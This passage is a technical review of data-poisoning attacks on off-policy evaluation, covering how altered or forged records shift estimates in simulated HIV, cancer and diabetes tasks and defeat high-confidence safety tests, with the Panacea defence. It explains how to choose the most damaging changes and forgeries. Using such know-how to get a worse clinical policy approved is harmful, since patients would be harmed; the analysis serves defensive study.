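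Normalised weights may offer some protection against this kind of attack. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalisation reduces the importance of any single record, especially when rewards are spread evenly along the trajectory. Weighted importance sampling resisted their attack in most of their simulations, though not in Mountain Car. Another possible reason, based on the influence function, is that an attacker who changes only states leaves the returns alone and can only shift weight between trajectories. If all the returns are similar, this barely changes the estimate. The forged trajectory in the earlier example did so much damage because it had both a huge weight and a return far from the average.

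### How errors travel back from later states

Basic direct methods don't use importance weights, but they are vulnerable through the Bellman equation, which ties each state's value to that of the next state. If the fitted value of a later state is wrong, the error spreads back to every state that leads to it, and at each step back it is multiplied only by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.98, an error in the value of a state that every patient reaches ten steps later changes the starting state's estimated value by 82 per cent of the original error.

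Errors in rewards add up along the way. Suppose every recorded reward is too high by the same amount e, and the process has no fixed end. The resulting error E in the value must satisfy the same equation as the value itself:

$$E=e+\gamma E\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E=\frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

With the discount factor γ = 0.98 that Lobo and colleagues used for the HIV simulation, the error in the policy value is 50 times the error in each reward. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 times. If the method counts only the first 50 steps, the error at γ = 0.98 is about 32 times the error in each reward.

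The factor of 50 is less serious than it sounds, because true rewards accumulate in the same way. If all the rewards are 1 per cent too high, the value is also 1 per cent too high. The accumulation matters most when the true rewards are small or largely cancel out, because a modest, steady error can then exceed the true value. The factor of 50 also depends on the attacker having altered every record, so it cannot on its own explain why altering a few is enough.

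A single altered state can create the same accumulation, however. Imagine a state in which clinicians took the new policy's preferred action only once. The patient received a reward of 1 and went home, so the correct value is 1. If an attacker changes the record to show the patient staying in the same state, a method that fits each state separately will count that reward as repeating forever. The state's estimated value Q must then satisfy Q = 1 + 0.98Q, which gives 50.

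This works because no other record contradicts the false one. Gottesman and colleagues studied a direct method that estimates the value of each state and action by averaging over similar logged steps, called neighbours. In a simulated navigation task, they thinned out the data in two regions and repeated the experiment 200 times. Steps that had few neighbours and led to rewards had much more influence on the estimate than steps in a dense region. In the thinned region that led to no reward, influence was extremely low. So an attacker would look for a step that the evaluation policy relies on, that has few neighbours in the log, and that leads to rewards.

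Real hospital data contain steps like this without any attacker. Gottesman and colleagues applied the method to 346 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure, 6,863 steps in all. Removing one step would have changed the estimated policy value by 29 per cent. That step recorded a sharp, untreated drop in blood pressure in a patient who was alert and otherwise stable. An intensive-care doctor judged that it was either a measurement error or a brief drop of no clinical importance. After the researchers replaced the reading with the patient's last normal one, the step's influence fell below 5 per cent, their threshold for flagging a step. The 29 per cent figure is specific to this dataset and estimator.

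### Reading off the influence of each reward

For linear Bellman residual minimisation, one can work out exactly how much each reward counts. For logged step i, collect the features φ that multiply the coefficients η in the residual:

$$d_i=\phi(s_i,a_i)-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s_i')\,\phi(s_i',a')$$

The residual is then d_i·η − r_i. Stack the d_i as the rows of a matrix D and the rewards in a vector r. With equal weight on every record, the method minimises ‖Dη − r‖². Setting the derivative 2Dᵀ(Dη − r) to zero gives

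$$\hat\eta=(D^{\top}D)^{-1}D^{\top}r$$

provided that the inverse exists. The policy value is φ₀·η̂, where φ₀ is the average of the features over starting states and the evaluation policy's actions. Therefore

$$\hat V=\phi_0^{\top}(D^{\top}D)^{-1}D^{\top}r=\sum_i u_i r_i,\qquad u_i=\phi_0^{\top}(D^{\top}D)^{-1}d_i$$

The estimate is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weight u_i on reward i is that reward's influence score. Because the sum is linear, the score gives the exact effect of a change of any size. For example, raising reward i by 3 raises the estimate by 3u_i. A penalty on large coefficients, which Lobo and colleagues also used, changes the matrix in the middle but keeps the estimate linear in the rewards.

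Lobo and colleagues' version of this score has an extra factor of 4, which appears to be a mistake. Differentiating the squared residuals puts a 2 in the matrix to be inverted and another 2 in the term that multiplies the inverse, so they cancel. Adding up the u_i gives another check. If the features can represent a constant and no trajectory ends, raising every reward by e must raise the value by e/(1 − γ), so the u_i must add up to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.98 this sum is 50, but the extra factor would make it 200. The extra factor wouldn't change an attack on rewards much, since multiplying every score by 4 changes neither their order nor their signs.

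The scores always add up to 50, but some records can have much higher scores than others. Suppose nine-tenths of patients start in state A, one-tenth start in state B, and none change state. The log contains the new policy's action 999 times in A and once in B. With a separate coefficient for each state, every reward in A has a score of 0.9 × 50/999, or about 0.045. The single reward in B has a score of 0.1 × 50 = 5, about 111 times as much. Raising that one reward by 1 adds 5 to the estimated policy value. An attacker would have to raise 111 rewards in A by 1 each to get the same increase.

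The effect of altering a state has no such simple formula, because the states enter the matrix D and so affect the weights u_i. Altering one state can therefore change how much every other reward counts toward the estimate.

### Two ways into a doubly robust estimate

Lobo and colleagues point out that a doubly robust estimate gives an attacker two targets, the fitted value and the weights that correct it.

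The example with 1,000 trajectories shows which distortions leave the estimate unchanged. Assume that rewards come only at the end and that there is no discounting. If the fitted value is 0.30 everywhere, the corrections from untampered data cancel and the estimate is 0.30. If tampering raises the fitted value to 0.60, the weighted returns still average 0.30, so the correction is −0.30 and the estimate is again 0.30. If the fitted value is right but tampering halves every weight, the correction is still zero and the estimate stays at 0.30. With both distortions, the correction is −0.15, half what it should be, and the estimate is 0.45. Normalising the weights would fix a uniform halving, but tampering rarely changes all weights by the same factor.

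Even an accurate fit gives little protection against a forged return. If an attacker adds the trajectory with weight 1,024 and return 1 to the honest data, and the fitted value stays at 0.30, the correction multiplies the difference between 1 and 0.30 by 1,024. The ordinary doubly robust estimate then rises to 1.02. With normalised weights it rises to 0.65, the same as under weighted importance sampling. The fitted value removes only the part of the return that it predicted, and an attacker can choose a return that differs from the prediction.

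In practice, the same altered records often affect both parts of the estimate. Lobo and colleagues fitted both the value function and the behaviour policy to the log under attack. Jiang and Li recommend fitting the value function on one subset of the data and computing the corrections on another, which keeps the estimate unbiased when no records have been altered. But if the attacker has altered more than a few records, a random split will probably put some of them in both subsets.

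## How large were the errors when researchers altered the data on purpose?

Altering about 5 per cent of the records can shift an off-policy estimate by more than 300 per cent or barely change it, depending on the task and the method. Most of the evidence comes from a study that Lobo and colleagues presented at a conference in August 2022. They named their attack DOPE, short for data poisoning attacks on off-policy evaluation (OPE). It is unrelated to the OPE benchmark of the same name.

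### How the attack chooses its changes

The attacker has to solve a problem with two levels. On the upper level, the attacker picks the changes δ. On the lower level, the unsuspecting analyst fits a behaviour policy or a value function to the altered records. With θ for the fitted coefficients and L for the loss that the fit minimises, the problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \hat V\big(\hat\theta(\delta),\,x+\delta\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta)$$

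with the same limits as before on the number and size of the changes. To try out a single set of changes, the attacker must repeat the analyst's whole fit. Problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that solves all of them, and the attacker also has an astronomical number of ways to choose which records to change.

The influence scores described earlier avoid both problems. Each score already includes the effect of refitting, so the attacker needs only one fit, on the unaltered data, and can work out the best change to each record separately.

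That best change depends on how its size is measured. In their main experiments, Lobo and colleagues measured it by adding up the absolute changes to a record's features. The attacker should then apply the whole perturbation limit to the feature whose score has the largest absolute value. Suppose a record has three features with scores of 0.2, −3 and 1, and the limit is 0.5. Lowering the second feature by 0.5 raises the estimate by about 1.5. The formula printed in the paper omits the absolute value, so an attacker following it would change the third feature instead and raise the estimate by only about 0.5. If the code has the same error, the attack was weaker than it could have been.

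A score is a slope at the unaltered data, so its predictions become less accurate as the changes grow. The attack therefore recalculates the estimate after making the changes. If the estimate does not move in the intended direction, the attack shrinks all the changes by the same factor until it does.

The changes found this way stay within the allowed limits, so the worst-case error is at least as large as the error they cause. A measured error of zero therefore does not prove that the estimate is safe. Lobo and colleagues also tried a variant that fits the changes into the limits differently, and neither version consistently caused larger errors.

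### Five simulated tasks

For each task, Lobo and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the evaluation policy, a reasonably good policy that always takes the same action in a given state. The behaviour policy was the same, except that it took random actions 10 per cent of the time for HIV and 5 per cent of the time for the other tasks.

| Task | Decision at each step | Trajectories × steps | Discount factor | Direction of attack | Trajectories that match the evaluation policy throughout |
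|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | chemotherapy or none | 500 × 30 | 0.95 | up | about 234 |
| HIV | one of four treatments | 1,000 × 50 | 0.98 | down | about 20 |
| Gridworld | one of two moves towards a far corner | 500 × 50 | 0.95 | down | about 141 |
| Cartpole | which way to push a cart to keep a pole upright | 1,000 × 100 | 0.98 | up | about 80 |
| Mountain Car | forward, backward or no push | 250 × 150 | 0.99 | up | 1 or 2 |

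The paper lists the cartpole settings under a second "Cancer" heading, presumably by mistake. The last column is calculated from the paper's settings and does not appear in the paper. In HIV, for example, the behaviour policy takes the evaluation policy's action with probability 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925, if its random choices cover all four treatments equally. The chance of doing so 50 times in a row is 0.925⁵⁰, or about 2 per cent. Because the evaluation policy never takes any other action, all other trajectories have importance weights close to zero.

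Altering 5 per cent of the records is therefore a bigger change than it sounds, because the estimates can depend on very few trajectories. In the HIV data, 5 per cent is 2,500 of 50,000 records, more than twice the 1,000 or so in the roughly 20 trajectories that carry nearly all the weight. In Mountain Car, importance sampling relies on one or two trajectories even before any tampering, or about eight if a typical episode ends after 100 steps.

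Lobo and colleagues attacked the direct method of Bellman residual minimisation, three forms of importance sampling, and the weighted doubly robust estimator. All the fitted value functions were linear, and the attack changed only the recorded states. Their framework also works with neural networks, but the influence scores require much more computation as the number of coefficients grows. In cartpole and Mountain Car, the inner-layer features mentioned earlier partly made up for this.

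### What the attack achieved

The main results are percentage changes in the estimated policy value when the perturbation is limited to half a σ. Each range is a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of the middle half of the runs. This average is stable, but it leaves out the runs in which the attack did the most damage.

| Task | Direct method | Weighted importance sampling | Per-decision importance sampling | Consistent weighted per-decision | Weighted doubly robust |
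|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7 | 9.0–10.7 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.09–0.24 | 140–893 |
| Gridworld | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 25.5–27.3 |
| Cartpole | 0 | 0.02–0.05 | 4.5–41 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 0.05–0.07 | 100 | 98–99.6 | 47–99 | 0.02–0.03 |

In nine of the 25 combinations of method and task, the estimate changed by at least 25 per cent, and in 15 it changed by less than 4 per cent. Every method had a large error in at least one task. The direct method and the doubly robust estimator had very large errors in the HIV task but very small ones in Mountain Car, where all three forms of importance sampling had large errors.

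The paper's ranking of the methods is therefore hard to accept as a general rule. Lobo and colleagues describe the effect on the two normalised methods as "almost negligible", which is true in four tasks but not in Mountain Car. They also say per-decision importance sampling did very badly in HIV, where its error was about 2 per cent, but don't mention gridworld or Mountain Car, where its error was near 100 per cent. Their favourable view of weighted importance sampling also conflicts with what Ozisik and Thomas found when they added whole trajectories.

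### The strange result in Mountain Car

The 100 per cent error of weighted importance sampling in Mountain Car has a confidence interval of zero width, and it's hard to see how the formula could produce such an error. In the usual version of this task, the car receives −1 for every step until it reaches the top. At a discount factor of 0.99, a car that reaches the top in 100 steps has a return of about −63, and one that hasn't reached it after 150 steps has about −78. An upward error of 100 per cent would put the estimate at zero, but the formula takes a weighted average of such returns, which cannot be higher than the best of them.

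Lobo and colleagues may have used different rewards, which would resolve the puzzle. Otherwise, the weights most likely fell to almost zero. If an attacker changes a recorded state enough, the evaluation policy would choose a different action from the logged one, and the weight of the whole trajectory would drop to almost zero. With 1,875 changes across 250 trajectories, an attacker could do this to every trajectory. The formula would then divide zero by zero, and code that prevents this by adding a tiny number to the denominator would return zero.

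The same explanation fits the errors of nearly 100 per cent for per-decision importance sampling in Mountain Car and gridworld. That method doesn't normalise its weights, so its estimate shrinks to zero along with them. In gridworld all rewards are positive and the attack pushed the estimate down, so it couldn't fall below zero. In cartpole the attack pushed the estimate up, with no upper limit, and the error reached billions of per cent. Lobo and colleagues attacked each task in only one direction, so much of the difference between 98 per cent and 41 billion per cent may come from the direction of the attack.

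Some of the zero scores are doubtful too. The evaluation policy makes all-or-nothing choices, which have no useful slope. Lobo and colleagues therefore computed the scores by replacing these choices with probabilities that switch very steeply from one action to another. Such a curve is almost flat away from the switching point, so a record can have a score near zero even though a moderate change to its state would flip the policy's choice. The attack would skip that record.

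### How many records did they alter?

The main table probably reports errors for a corrupted share of about 5 per cent, although its caption gives the share as 1.0, which by the paper's definition means every record. If every record had been corrupted, we could learn little from the table about small amounts of tampering. However, the introduction attributes errors of more than 340 per cent in HIV and 100 per cent in Mountain Car to altering 3 to 5 per cent of the states, and these match the table. A separate HIV experiment at 5 per cent also produced errors of similar size for every method. Lobo and colleagues published their code, so someone could check the share by running it.

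Another passage says that altering only 0.05 per cent of the data is enough to cause a significant error. The experiment varied the share from 0 to 10 per cent in steps of 2 percentage points, so it never tested a share that small. The 0.05 was probably meant as a fraction, which is 5 per cent. Repeating the smaller figure would suggest that an attacker needs to alter a hundred times less data than the evidence supports. The conference version has the same two discrepancies, so a later revision did not introduce them. The paper also gives the number of datasets as five in one place and ten in another.

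The curves of error against perturbation limit always rise, partly because Lobo and colleagues required the attack to do at least as much damage at a larger limit as it had done at a smaller one. This is reasonable, since an attacker can always reuse a smaller change. But it means the smooth curves are not evidence that the search works reliably, and Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that such a trend was hard to get without the requirement.

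### What a percentage error means here

All these percentages compare the estimate from altered data with the estimate from unaltered data, not with the true policy value. Lobo and colleagues did not report the true value, although one can find it in a simulator by running the policy many times. If the original estimate was poor, an attack could move it closer to the true value and still count as a large error.

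Percentage errors also become very large when the original estimate is close to zero. A shift of 5 is a 50 per cent error if the estimate was 10, and a 1,000 per cent error if it was 0.5. The paper's headline figure comes from the HIV task, the only one in which Lobo and colleagues normalised the rewards. If they did so by subtracting the average reward, the policy value may have been near zero, and an ordinary shift would produce a very large percentage error. Readers cannot check this because the tables contain no values in the original units.

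The largest errors are also not necessarily the most dangerous. If cartpole gave its usual reward of 1 per step, no policy could have a value above about 43, so an estimate in the billions would be obviously wrong. The 9 to 11 per cent error in the cancer simulation is harder to notice and could do more harm. The current policy there already does what the new one would do about 97 per cent of the time, so their true values are probably close, and an error of a few per cent might be enough to make the worse policy look better.

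### More random behaviour policies

Lobo and colleagues kept the behaviour policy close to the evaluation policy to create cases that were hard to attack. To test whether a larger difference would matter, they repeated the HIV experiment with 5 per cent and 25 per cent of actions chosen at random, altering 5 per cent of the records each time.

| Method | Error with 5% random actions | Error with 25% random actions |
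|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 334% | 427% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 118% | 1,489% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 1.61% | 2.59% |
| Consistent weighted per-decision | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.006% | 0.0% |

The researchers expected larger errors because a bigger difference between the policies makes some weights very large and forces the fitted value function to extrapolate. The doubly robust estimator uses both the weights and the value function, and its error grew most, by a factor of more than twelve. But these errors are averages over only five trials, and the main table's interval for the same estimator runs from 140 to 893 per cent, so the exact factor is unreliable.

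A small error in these tables means that altering the data barely moved the estimate, which is useful only if the estimate was right to begin with. For example, weighted importance sampling appears even safer as the data get worse. With 25 per cent random actions, altering the records moved its estimate by 0.0 per cent. But the chance that a trajectory matches the evaluation policy for all 50 steps is then 0.8125⁵⁰, or about 1 in 32,000, so a log of 1,000 trajectories would most likely contain none, and the estimate would rest on almost no relevant data. An estimator that always returned the same number would also show zero error.

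Policies can differ much more in practice than in these simulations, as they did in the vasopressin study. The HIV results therefore suggest that direct and doubly robust estimates could be more vulnerable in hospitals than in the main table, though nobody has tested this on hospital trajectories.

### Random changes and the attacker's knowledge

Changes in random directions did almost no damage compared with the full attack. For this comparison, Lobo and colleagues again altered 5 per cent of the records, but with perturbation limits of up to a quarter of σ, and they averaged the random results over 50 trials. If they averaged increases and decreases together, these would largely cancel, and a single unlucky set of random errors could be worse than the average suggests. But the gap was so wide in most tasks that the direction of the changes must matter a great deal.

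Lobo and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge and did not test how much damage a less informed one could do. The errors would presumably be smaller. An attacker who could also rewrite outcomes, however, would have an easier job than one who can only change states. Qiu and colleagues criticise another common restriction, a fixed limit on changes to each record, as inefficient for the attacker. Their attack on policy learning instead limits the total change across the dataset and puts most of it into the records that matter most. Nobody seems to have tried this against an OPE method.

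The linear models could bias the results either way. A linear model has few coefficients, so one altered record affects the estimate in every state, but thousands of unaltered records also determine those coefficients and limit the change. A neural network can fit an unusual record without changing its estimates much elsewhere, but it can also make large errors in states with little data.

### Later attacks

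As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the 2022 study or a new attack on OPE methods for decisions with many steps. Related attacks have other targets. Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits*, interfere with an evaluation based on logged data by altering the model that assigns the rewards, not the logged records. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) describes an attacker who adds false records to a log to steer what an algorithm learns from it. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025), the attacker deletes or copies up to 20 records from a trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses, aiming to make the loans look profitable.

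The closest successor is a preprint from July 2026. Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, attacks a doubly robust estimate of the effect of a single treatment. This is OPE with one step, because the average effect of a treatment is the value of treating everybody minus the value of treating nobody. With e(x) for the probability that a person with characteristics x gets the treatment, and μ₁ and μ₀ for the predicted outcomes with and without it, a treated person with outcome y contributes

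$$\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)+\frac{y-\mu_1(x)}{e(x)}$$

and the estimate is the average contribution. Suppose that people like this one get the treatment only 2 per cent of the time, and that the outcome is 5 below the prediction. The last term is then −5/0.02 = −250, and adding this one record to 1,566 others lowers the estimate by about 0.16.

Kim's attacker adds records instead of altering them. Each added record pairs a real participant's characteristics with an outcome near the edge of the normal range, and the attacker may use each participant's characteristics only once. If the fitted models stay fixed, each possible record has a known effect, so adding the records with the largest effects gives the exact worst case. When the analyst refits the models, Kim chooses the records using a two-part score like that of Lobo and colleagues, then reruns the analysis to measure the actual shift.

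In simulations with 1,500 people and a true effect of 0.5, adding 15 records lowered the estimate by 0.11 when coverage was good, 0.41 when it was moderate and 1.76 when it was poor. The attack hid most of the real benefit when coverage was moderate and made it look like harm when coverage was poor. Adding records chosen at random from the same list had almost no effect. Poor coverage had the same effect in this simpler setting as the extra random actions did in HIV.

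Refitting the models prevented much of the damage from larger attacks. At moderate coverage, adding 5 per cent more records would have shifted the estimate by 2.25 if the models had stayed fixed, but it shifted by 0.51 after refitting. Copies of the worst record did half as much damage as the same number of different records, because the refitted models adapted to the copies.

Kim also attacked real data, which the 2022 study did not. In the original analysis of 1,566 Americans, people who quit smoking gained 3.40 kg more over ten years than those who kept smoking, with a standard error of 0.44 kg. Adding 16 records could lower that estimate by 1.34 kg or raise it by 1.48 kg, about three standard errors either way. Both results are well outside the original 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2.5 to 4.3 kg. When the added records equalled 5 per cent of the original data, the estimate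 fell to 0.04 kg.

These figures are easier to interpret than the 2022 percentages because they are in kilograms and come with a standard error. But nobody knows the true effect in the smoking data, and Kim's attacker also has full knowledge of the analysis. Smoking cessation is a single decision, so the importance weight has only one factor. In a hospital stay with ten or fifty decisions, the weight is a product of many factors, and no experiment on real records has yet measured what an attacker could do in that case.

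## Does a statistical safety guarantee survive altered data?

A rule based on a lower confidence bound accounts for an unlucky sample, but it may not protect against a few false records. In 2020, Ozisik and Thomas tested two such rules, and one approved a worse policy after they added a single fabricated trajectory to 1,500 real ones.

### How the safety test works

The idea goes back to 2015, when *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) introduced a method that let users choose the lowest performance they would accept and how confident they wanted to be of achieving it. Thomas et al. (2019) described a general framework in which users define undesirable behaviour and the algorithm must avoid it with high probability. They called such algorithms "Seldonian", after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon (Stanford News, 2019).

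In reinforcement learning, the behaviour to avoid is usually replacing the current policy with a worse one. With δ for the acceptable risk of failure, often 0.05, the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(V(\pi_{\text{returned}})\ge V(\pi_b)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

An algorithm that always returned the current policy would meet this condition, so a useful one must also often find real improvements. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts this guarantee, which concerns the probability of a bad outcome, with those of newer conformal methods, which limit only the expected loss.

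Several Seldonian algorithms rely on a safety test. The test takes the average of the weighted returns X_i = ρ_i G_i and subtracts a margin given by the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The new policy passes if L is at least V(π_b), which Ozisik and Thomas assume is known. Here b is the largest value any X_i could take. They scale returns to between 0 and 1, so for ordinary importance sampling b equals the largest possible weight, ρ_max. With 1,500 trajectories and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is 0.0316. If the two policies were identical, every weight would be 1 and the margin would be 0.03. If the largest possible weight is 1,024, as with the earlier forged ten-step trajectory, the margin is 32.4.

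The inequality holds if the X_i are independent, lie between 0 and b, and all have the same expected value, which here has to be V(π_e). Importance sampling ensures that expected value for every trajectory the behaviour policy really produced, but not for a fabricated one, whose X_i the attacker can choose and sets to b. Independence fails as well, since the attacker adds identical copies. Only the limits of 0 and b still hold. The 5 per cent risk covers bad luck in sampling, not an attacker who picks the worst possible values. Asking for 99 per cent confidence widens the margin but relies on the same assumptions.

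### The security constant

Ozisik and Thomas define a security constant, α, to measure how far an attack can raise L. Suppose the new policy is worse than the current one and an attacker adds k fabricated trajectories. The test is secure with constant α if, after any such attack, the policy still has less than a δ chance of passing when the threshold rises from V(π_b) to V(π_b) + α. A larger α means an attack can raise L further.

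The most damaging forgery combines the largest possible weight with a return of 1, because L increases with both. How much it raises L also depends on the real data. If the real weighted returns average m, then k such forgeries raise the average by (ρ_max − m)·k/(n + k), which is largest when m is zero. Adding records also shrinks the margin slightly, because the dataset is now bigger. Together, the two effects give the constant for ordinary importance sampling:

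$$\alpha'_{\text{IS}}=\rho_{\max}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\frac{k}{n+k}\right)$$

For weighted importance sampling (WIS), where ρ_min is the smallest possible weight, it is

$$\alpha'_{\text{WIS}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\frac{k\,\rho_{\max}}{\rho_{\min}+k\,\rho_{\max}}$$

The prime marks these as upper limits. Calculating the exact constant would require knowing which datasets the behaviour policy can produce, so the formulas cover every dataset that any policy could produce.

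Take 1,500 real trajectories, one forgery, 95 per cent confidence and a largest weight of 1,024. The square roots are 0.031600 and 0.031590, and 1/1,501 is 0.000666. For ordinary importance sampling the constant is therefore

$$1{,}024\times(0.000011+0.000666)\approx 0.69$$

For WIS, the last term is almost exactly 1 whenever ρ_min is tiny, so the constant is about 1.00. Ozisik and Thomas's claim that this constant is much smaller than the one for ordinary importance sampling is true for very large weights. With one forgery among 1,501 trajectories, the largest weight must exceed about 1,480 for the claim to hold.

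A rise of 1.00 is the whole range of possible returns, so in the worst case one forged trajectory can make the worst possible policy look perfect under WIS. This requires real trajectories that provide almost no information about the new policy. If the real trajectories' weights averaged 1 and the WIS estimate started at 0.30, the same forgery would raise it to 0.58.

One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked what a constant of 1 or more could mean, given that no policy value exceeds 1. Such a constant still describes how far L can move, because the ordinary estimate can exceed 1. But nobody could use it to repair a test, because raising the threshold by 1 or more would put it above the value of every possible policy, unless the current policy's value were 0.

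### What happened in the experiments

In the first task, an agent moves across a 3 × 3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and gets a reward of 1, discounted for the time taken, if it arrives. The second task uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. An insulin pump's calculator sets the dose before each meal using two adjustable parameters, and the reward falls as the patient's blood sugar moves away from its best level. A policy here is a pair of probability distributions from which to draw the two parameters. Each record contains one draw of the pair and its return, so it involves a single decision and has a single weight.

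For each task, Ozisik and Thomas picked a current policy and a worse new one, and ran each policy 10,000 times to find its true value. Unlike the 2022 results, theirs therefore show how much value would be lost by switching to the new policy.

| Task | True value of current policy | True value of new policy | Forgeries needed, ordinary importance sampling | Forgeries needed, WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
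| Grid-world | 0.797 | 0.728 | 49 | 1 |
| Diabetes simulator | 0.218 | 0.145 | 49 | 1 |

The experiment generated 1,500 real trajectories, added up to about 150 copies of the best forgery, and averaged L over 750 trials. The new policy passed in about 0 per cent of trials until the average L reached the current policy's value, and in about 100 per cent after that.

Another reviewer pointed out that the attack represents the worst case and that nobody knows how much milder real errors would be. In the grid-world, the forged trajectory is arguably impossible. Ozisik and Thomas find the largest weight by repeating the state and action with the highest probability ratio for the whole episode. An agent that repeats one move in one square never reaches the far corner, so it cannot also earn the best return. They accept that someone who knows the task might be able to detect such trajectories.

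A forgery against WIS can be much less extreme, though. If the real weights average 1 and the estimate from the real data is correct, one forged trajectory with a return of 1 needs a weight of about 880 in the grid-world and about 210 in the diabetes simulator to get the worse policy approved. Ten steps with a ratio of 2 give a weight of 1,024, which is enough for either. These thresholds are calculated from the formula for L and the true values above, and the paper does not report them.

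### Why it took exactly 49

It seems odd that a grid and a diabetic patient should need the same number of forgeries under ordinary importance sampling. The paper doesn't explain this, but the number follows from the formula for L. (The calculation is not Ozisik and Thomas's own.) After k forgeries, L is the contribution of the real data plus

$$\rho_{\max}\left(\frac{k}{n+k}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2(n+k)}}\right)$$

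where ln 20 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. When ρ_max is huge, only the sign of the bracket matters. For n = 1,500 and k = 48 the two terms are 0.03101 and 0.03111, so the bracket is negative and L is far below zero. At k = 49 they are 0.03163 and 0.03110, and L shoots up. The policies, the rewards and the patient have no effect on the answer as long as ρ_max is above about 170. At 99 per cent confidence the answer would be 60.

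It is therefore hard to read the 49 forgeries as a sign of resilience, because they first have to cancel a margin that makes the test useless even on untampered data. With a largest weight of 1,024, L is about 32 below the estimate on that data. No policy value can exceed 1, so the test would reject every new policy, including a perfect one. The analyst would need about 157 million trajectories to bring the margin down to 0.1.

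Other work on untampered data describes the same weakness. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) reports that bounds of this type can be very loose, and derives its own from a value function instead. Jiang and Li found that ordinary importance sampling produced much smaller gains than their doubly robust method in Mountain Car, mainly because it could not accept policies that differed too much from the current one. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data, needs about a tenth as much data, according to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), but its bounds are only approximately valid.

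More data would not solve the problem either, because a larger log narrows the margin the attacker has to overcome. The number of forgeries needed grows only with the square root of the number of real trajectories, so the attacker needs a smaller share of the records. An attacker needs 49 forgeries for 1,500 real trajectories (3.2 per cent of the enlarged dataset) and 151 for 15,000 (1.0 per cent).

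### The guarantee that weighted importance sampling never had

With WIS the margin is only 0.03, so the test can approve good policies. But the reviewer who found the use of the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality confusing also doubted that it suits either method, because ordinary weighted returns are unbounded and WIS is biased. Ozisik and Thomas avoid the first problem by assuming finite episodes and a finite number of states and actions, which in principle caps the weights, though the cap is enormous. They concede the second problem. Normalising the weights makes every X_i depend on all of them, so the values are no longer independent and the inequality does not apply.

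The paper does not address another problem with the margin, which is calculated as if each normalised value X_i were at most 1. By the paper's own definition, the average of these values cannot exceed 1, but a single X_i can be almost as large as n when one trajectory has nearly all the weight. With a range of 1,500, the margin would be 47 instead of 0.03, and the test would be as useless as the ordinary one.

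Ozisik and Thomas therefore judge WIS by a weaker standard, quasi-security. A test meets it if, under attack and with its raised threshold, it approves the bad policy no more often than the untampered test does. They include WIS because it usually works better in practice and needs less data. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound for normalised weights when the task is a single decision. The diabetes task is a single decision, so a valid bound was available in principle.

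### Panacea

The attack works by means of one enormous weight, so the obvious defence is to forbid enormous weights. Ozisik and Thomas's algorithm, Panacea, replaces every weight above some cap c with c itself. The user chooses α, the largest rise in L that they will tolerate, and an upper limit k on the number of fabricated trajectories. Panacea then solves the formula for the security constant backwards to find c. For ordinary importance sampling that gives

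$$c=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\frac{k}{n+k}}$$

With α = 0.1 and n = 1,500, the cap is about 148 for one forgery and about 3.1 for 49 forgeries. Knowing about Panacea doesn't help an attacker, because the best forgery is still the one with the largest weight and return.

The next table gives the number of forgeries after which the worse policy passed. "None" means it still failed with about 150 forgeries, and a dash means Ozisik and Thomas did not try that setting.

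| | No cap | α = 5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, diabetes | 49 | 49 | 53 | 59 | none | – |
| Ordinary, grid-world | 49 | 50 | 55 | 68 | none | – |
| WIS, diabetes | 1 | – | 1 | 65 | – | 65 |
| WIS, grid-world | 1 | – | none | none | – | none |

The apparently large improvement from 1 forgery to 65, or to none at all, came in experiments that gave Panacea the exact number of forgeries each time, which no real user would know. The paper suggests setting a limit using known error rates from the software that processed the data. That might work for accidents, but an attacker's output has no known error rate. One reviewer noted that how realistic and how tight such a limit is could vary wildly between fields. A wrong guess can have a large effect. If the user allows for 5 forgeries at α = 0.1 and the data contain 49, the cap is about 30, and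 L can rise by 0.95.

Capping can also make the test reject good policies. It treats a forged trajectory the same as a real one that the new policy strongly favours, so a real trajectory with a weight of 1,024 may count for only 3.1. The estimate falls most for new policies that differ most from the current one. Ozisik and Thomas say that a lower cap reduces L and makes the current policy more likely to stay in place. With ordinary importance sampling, however, the cap also replaces ρ_max in the margin. A cap of 3.1 shrinks the margin from 32 to about 0.1, so the capped test can approve some policies that the uncapped test never could.

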